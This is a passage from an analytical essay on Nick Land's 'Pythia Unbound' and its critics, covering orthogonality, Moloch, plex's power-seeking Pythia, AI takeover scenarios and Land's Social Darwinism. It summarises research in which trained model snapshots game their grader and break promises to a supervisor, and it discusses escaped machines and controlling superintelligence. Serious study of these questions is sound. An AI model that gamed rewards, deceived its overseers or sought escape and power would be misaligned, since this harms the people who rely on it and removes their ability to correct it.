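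Land resists the separation. David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". According to the *Anthropol* summary, Land takes this as the foundation of orthogonality and notes that Hume put an "ought" into a sentence about what reason can't supply. The observation is neat, but Hume could have been expressing a passion of his own, and even if he was careless, that would not show that intelligence is good.

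The difficulty is plainer when we consider that simple copying programs might win. If Land values whatever wins, he would have to welcome a universe full of mindless replicators. If he values intelligence for itself, he would have to regret their victory, and then his case for intelligence can't depend on its winning. lumpenspace leans towards the second view and suggests that minds very unlike ours could still produce understanding and beauty. Many people would agree that this is better than a universe of paperclips, but they could still think it a terrible exchange for everyone now alive.

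### Evidence from trained models

Land's argument concerns minds that don't yet exist, but researchers have begun to measure how training changes what a model pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewarded finishing the task, while the other learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

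The copies of an early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when they believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% when they believed it wanted honesty. The copies of a late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time. More training had made the model much more responsive to what it thought would score well. The effect may not be general, since vigji (2026) did not find it in a small replication on the open model Olmo 3, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

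Other work examines why such a tendency would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

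These results partly support Land, because the models' behaviour changed as training went on, and the changes favoured a general strategy over narrow habits. But the strategy was to please the grader, which is much closer to wanting Dewey's button pressed than to cultivating one's own mind. Højmark and colleagues also point out that they can't tell from their measure whether a model seeks approval as a terminal goal or as a means to something else. And the changes came from the training process, whereas Land expects Pythia to examine its own goals and choose better ones.

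## How the post has been read and reused

Very little of the published response to Land concerns "Pythia Unbound" itself. The main exception is an argument on LessWrong after somebody reposted the text there, and much of that was about how it was reposted. Most critics discuss Land's wider claim that competition decides everything and that humans should not stand in its way. The journalists who made him better known in 2025 focused more on demons and Silicon Valley.

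### Moloch and the gardener

The best-known reply to Land from the circle around LessWrong is *Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). It uses the name of a demon from an Allen Ginsberg poem for situations in which competition makes everyone give up something they value. In one example, rats reach an island full of food and have time to make art. Once their population reaches the island's limit of ten thousand, a sect that forages instead of making art will leave more young than the others. Eventually no rat makes art, although none of them wanted this. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and cancer.

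Alexander borrows Gnon from Land. The name is a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God" and stands for whatever nature rewards and punishes. He also thinks Land is nearly right about where unrestrained competition leads. But Land wants people to comply with Gnon, and Alexander sees no reason to obey a process that produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars from the inside. He writes that Land got 99.9 percent of the way to understanding the future and then missed the last turn, the orthogonality thesis.

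Alexander's alternative is a "Gardener", a singleton with human values, which he thinks an intelligence explosion could produce. This is Yudkowsky's Friendly AI under another name, with the same difficulty of getting the goals right. Some commenters objected to Alexander's passing remark that a monarch is outside all competition, since real monarchs have to keep their generals and officials loyal. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and weapons would not need generals, but it would still have to keep its own parts working toward its goals.

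The essay also has a good answer to anyone who would cheer an escaping machine. Alexander cites Bostrom's suggestion that even people who would give the universe to some higher form of mind could keep a small part of it for humans. Alexander says a single machine could make such a bargain, but competition rules it out. Land's Pythia would rebuild the solar system as computing machinery. The Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass and catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so Pythia would lose almost nothing by sparing it. A strict maximizer would refuse even that loss, but a person who merely ranks intelligence very high has no reason to want everyone dead for so small a gain.

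### The quarrel on LessWrong

In September 2024, Jessica Taylor reviewed the book *Xenosystems* on LessWrong at great length and with some sympathy. She valued "Will-to-Think" most, and described herself as an extreme case of the drive it names. In a game at Stanford where friends guessed one another's highest value, someone guessed hers was computer science, and she did not object.

Taylor argued that a committed follower of Land and a committed builder of Friendly AI would agree about most of the next million years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the Sun's energy faster and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about how to use the resulting resources, which she regarded as a question of luxuries in the far future. The comparison works for resources but gives too little attention to people. Taylor suggested in a comment that a Friendly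 AI might scan humans into a simulation before dismantling them, and whether a machine did this would matter to those humans long before the million years had passed.

After reading the review, at least one reader looked up archived copies of Land's posts and found them overconfident and full of obvious gaps. Taylor agreed that they were overconfident. Another reader said that Land had turned out to be quite different from the figure in the memes.

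lumpenspace, who also defends the argument from selection pressure, then posted a selection of Land's texts for people who had read Taylor. It included "Pythia Unbound", in the reworded version, and began with "Hell-Baked", a post about Social Darwinism. An introduction by lumpenspace made fun of the site's users and their cuddle puddles. Many of them voted the post down.

One critic called the post propaganda. It opened by denying that Land's movement was fascist and offering "Social Darwinist" as a better label, which the critic thought would make gullible readers feel they were learning a forbidden truth. Another reader saw a mixture of edgy politics and poetic obscurity. A third spent about ten minutes trying to work out which words were Land's. When another user agreed that this was unclear, lumpenspace hinted that the two accounts belonged to one person, but later apologised and separated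 the editor's note from the rest of the post. The confusion was reasonable, especially as the editor had rewritten the texts. This also meant that anyone who disliked the prose was partly judging the editor's work.

The post also had defenders. One user voted for it because accelerationism needed better critics, and pointed out that nobody had named the standard works that would refute it.

lumpenspace's main defence was that the opening of "Pythia Unbound" passes an ideological Turing test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent would accept it. lumpenspace even claimed to have heard from reliable sources that Bostrom was satisfied with it. That may be so, but the achievement is small, since the opening closely follows a story that Dewey had told in earnest. Retelling the story fairly also does nothing to answer the orthogonality thesis. The critic who had complained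 of propaganda made this point by writing an imaginary dialogue between Land and a defender of the thesis, and asked lumpenspace to correct Land's lines. lumpenspace said the dialogue misrepresented Land but supplied no corrections, and recommended Taylor's essay on obliqueness instead. The critic, for their part, recommended *Meditations on Moloch* as the better treatment, while admitting that it says little about orthogonality beyond the statement that Land doesn't get it.

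A more useful exchange concerned whether selection has limits. One commenter argued that people can decide not to let selection run, much as a good enough immune system can hold off infection, and that a world government could in principle choose the future. lumpenspace replied that the only alternative to selection was stagnation. The commenter answered that people already select among ideas in their heads, and can discard a bad idea without being killed by it. This is a good reply because people survive this kind of selection and partly control it.

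### A Pythia to be prevented

The forum writer plex reused the name in a mid-2020s post called "Pythia". The post quotes Land's prophecies from the 1990s and does not use Dewey's button in its argument. For plex, Pythia is an endpoint towards which competing agents drift, a system that seeks power with extreme intelligence and values nothing else.

Plex argues that an agent models the consequences of its actions and acts on the model, so in a loose sense a possible future influences the present. Plex uses this to explain Land's claim that capitalism is an invasion from the future, without literal time travel. Plex then treats the Omohundro drives as forms of a single drive for power. More intelligent agents will usually increase their power faster, and, as in lumpenspace's argument, those that devote any resources to other values will fall behind. Finally, plex applies this to a singleton,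 whose internal parts may behave like small agents and compete for influence over the whole, so defeating every rival would not be enough to keep its values safe.

Up to this point plex's view is close to Land's. But plex thinks the outcome would be a catastrophe, in which everyone on Earth dies and the universe's potential goes to waste. Nor does plex think it inevitable. Other states may be metastable, like a ball in a hollow on a hillside that stays there unless something knocks it out. An AI with good values might check itself for drift, or restore an earlier copy of itself after finding corruption.

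A system would need a yearly risk of losing its values below about one in a hundred billion to have a 99 percent chance of keeping them for a billion years. Keeping several copies could help it reach that level. If each of three copies went wrong in one year out of ten thousand, and any sound copy could repair the others, all three would fail together in only one year out of a trillion. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies with the same design might all be persuaded by the same bad argument on the same day, so their failure rates couldn't simply be multiplied.

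Some computer scientists, including Roman Yampolskiy, have argued that nobody can fully verify or control a superintelligence. plex replies that the proofs mostly concern arbitrarily powerful systems or programs in general, so they don't rule out verifying and controlling a program that its builders chose because it was unusually easy to understand. This is a valid point, since programmers can prove that many programs will eventually stop, even though no method can determine this for every program. But it remains an open question whether anyone could build a superintelligence like that. plex considers today's methods, such as training by reward and having AIs monitor other AIs, wildly insufficient, and wants a permanent solution.

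Land's Pythia is a particular machine, which he urges to value intelligence for its own sake. The Pythia that plex describes has no single maker and seeks power. Intelligence is only its best tool for gaining power, so it might stop thinking about anything that didn't add to its control. Land might find that future as dull as Dewey's button. One person who replied to plex suggested that the danger was already present in another form, as a chain of arguments that persuades people that racing to build AI is the only reasonable choice. On that view, describing Pythia as nearly irresistible could help bring it about.

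### Fame in 2025 and 2026

Land became much more widely known in the autumn of 2025, after Conrad Flynn, a writer on the occult, discussed him on Tucker Carlson's show. The episode had aired by 6 October, when Muhammad (2025) called it recent in *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism*. Flynn told Carlson that people in the AI industry were trying to conjure demons and that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". Carlson puzzled over the numogram, a diagram that Land and his colleagues drew in the 1990s for a system of divination.

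In an interview for Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land said he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the technology industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He also thought Flynn and Carlson had the direction of influence backwards, because in his view the ideas come from the future. In *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he told Sobchak that possession is a way of saying that not all thoughts originate inside the self. But when she asked whether the CCRU's spirits, which it called lemurs, were allegories, he answered, "They're not metaphors." He went on to say that the only agency people have left is "alignment", a word AI researchers use for making the machine suit people, but which he used to mean cooperating with the process.

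The firmest evidence of Land's standing in Silicon Valley is that the investor Marc Andreessen named him as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, as The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reported. The profile also makes the much stronger claim that the people building the future are listening to him. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* counts Vice President JD Vance among the readers of his circle's blogs and mentions that the *Financial Times* had called Land an influence on the Trump administration. These reports show that Land is fashionable among powerful people, but not that any company has changed what it builds because of him. Commercial competition would explain most of the race for AI without him.

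Another profile, "Silicon Valley's Favourite Doomsaying Philosopher", comes from *The New Yorker* but also circulates in reposts. The Paris End (2026) mentions its title in a report on the Melbourne launch of *Unknown Lands*, the philosopher Vincent Lê's book about Land. Lê wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, well before the publicity. In June 2026 he also wrote about Land for Aeon, which had published Dewey's oracle story thirteen years earlier. *The no-human future* (Lê, 2026) distinguishes Land's thought from the accelerationism of terrorists and technology enthusiasts, who both see it as a weapon. On the American right, Pax Americana's *Nick Land* introduced him to readers of Blaze Media's magazine as a prophet who questions whether the future needs humans.

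### Social Darwinism and the AI argument

Many of these readers met Land's politics before his views on AI. He was a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. Its followers believe that universities, the media and officials together enforce progressive beliefs, and call them the Cathedral, a term from the blogger Mencius Moldbug (Curtis Yarvin). Land's own remedy is exit, the freedom to leave a society and start another, rather than trying to win arguments or votes within it. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk* focuses on Land, Moldbug and Yudkowsky.

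In "Hell-Baked", Land denies that neoreaction is fascist but accepts the label Social Darwinist, by which he means that natural selection applies to every part of human life. He argues that everything people value came out of an immense slaughter, and that whatever escapes selection decays. According to Taylor's review, Land rejects white nationalism. He told Sobchak that large-scale immigration alarms him "because I like liberalism", which he thinks depends on trust and respect for procedure.

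The New World reports that Land believes in "race realism", the idea that there are average differences between ethnic groups, and that he rejects the postwar ethical order on that basis. It calls these ideas repellent. Spike Art Magazine accuses him of antisemitism but gives no examples.

Taylor was untroubled by Land's politics because he thought someone so averse to mass movements could hardly be a threat, except very indirectly. That judgement looks less safe a year later. According to Compact, the inner circle of the second Trump administration includes religious conservatives, ethno-nationalists and technology investors, much like the three factions Land had identified within neoreaction. Land said he had not foreseen this and was in "back to the drawing board mode". The resemblance shows that ideas from a movement that despised elections can gain power through them, though it doesn't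 prove that Land influenced anyone.

Somebody could reject everything Land says about race and democracy and still believe that self-improving machines will outcompete the rest, and lumpenspace's later essay argues for this with hardly any politics. But Land bases both his politics and his AI argument on the premise that selection is the only source of value and that protection from it is either harmful or futile. lumpenspace put "Hell-Baked" first in the repost because it introduces the Darwinism beneath the AI argument. Critics who bring up Social Darwinism are therefore addressing that argument too. Social Darwinism also worries people who have no quarrel with Land's politics in particular. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards asked whether even Alexander was too friendly to it.

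The philosopher Reza Negarestani attacked this premise in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published by Triple Ampersand in December 2025. He accuses Land of replacing reasons with inevitability. He argues that if whatever wins is right, objections can be dismissed as symptoms of fear instead of being answered.

Negarestani argues that selection cannot be the final standard because its results depend on the environment, which people can redesign. He draws on the Russian thinker Alexander Bogdanov, who held that selection acts on parts and wholes at many scales and can favour cooperation as well as combat. Negarestani grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped minds to evolve, but denies that this makes winning a test of truth. Someone can win a game by cheating, but we can call it cheating only because the game has rules that don't depend on who wins.

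Negarestani uses "the inhuman" to mean the human power to revise what humans are, and he thinks people should use it. He wants these revisions to be subject to criticism, with some way of showing that a change was a mistake. This is a strong objection to Land's praise for Pythia, since an escaped machine that had removed its critics would have nobody left to correct it. It is a weaker objection to Land's forecast, because a community that reasons well and corrects its errors could still lose to a faster machine. Negarestani also accepts that some processes pass the point where people can control them by thinking.
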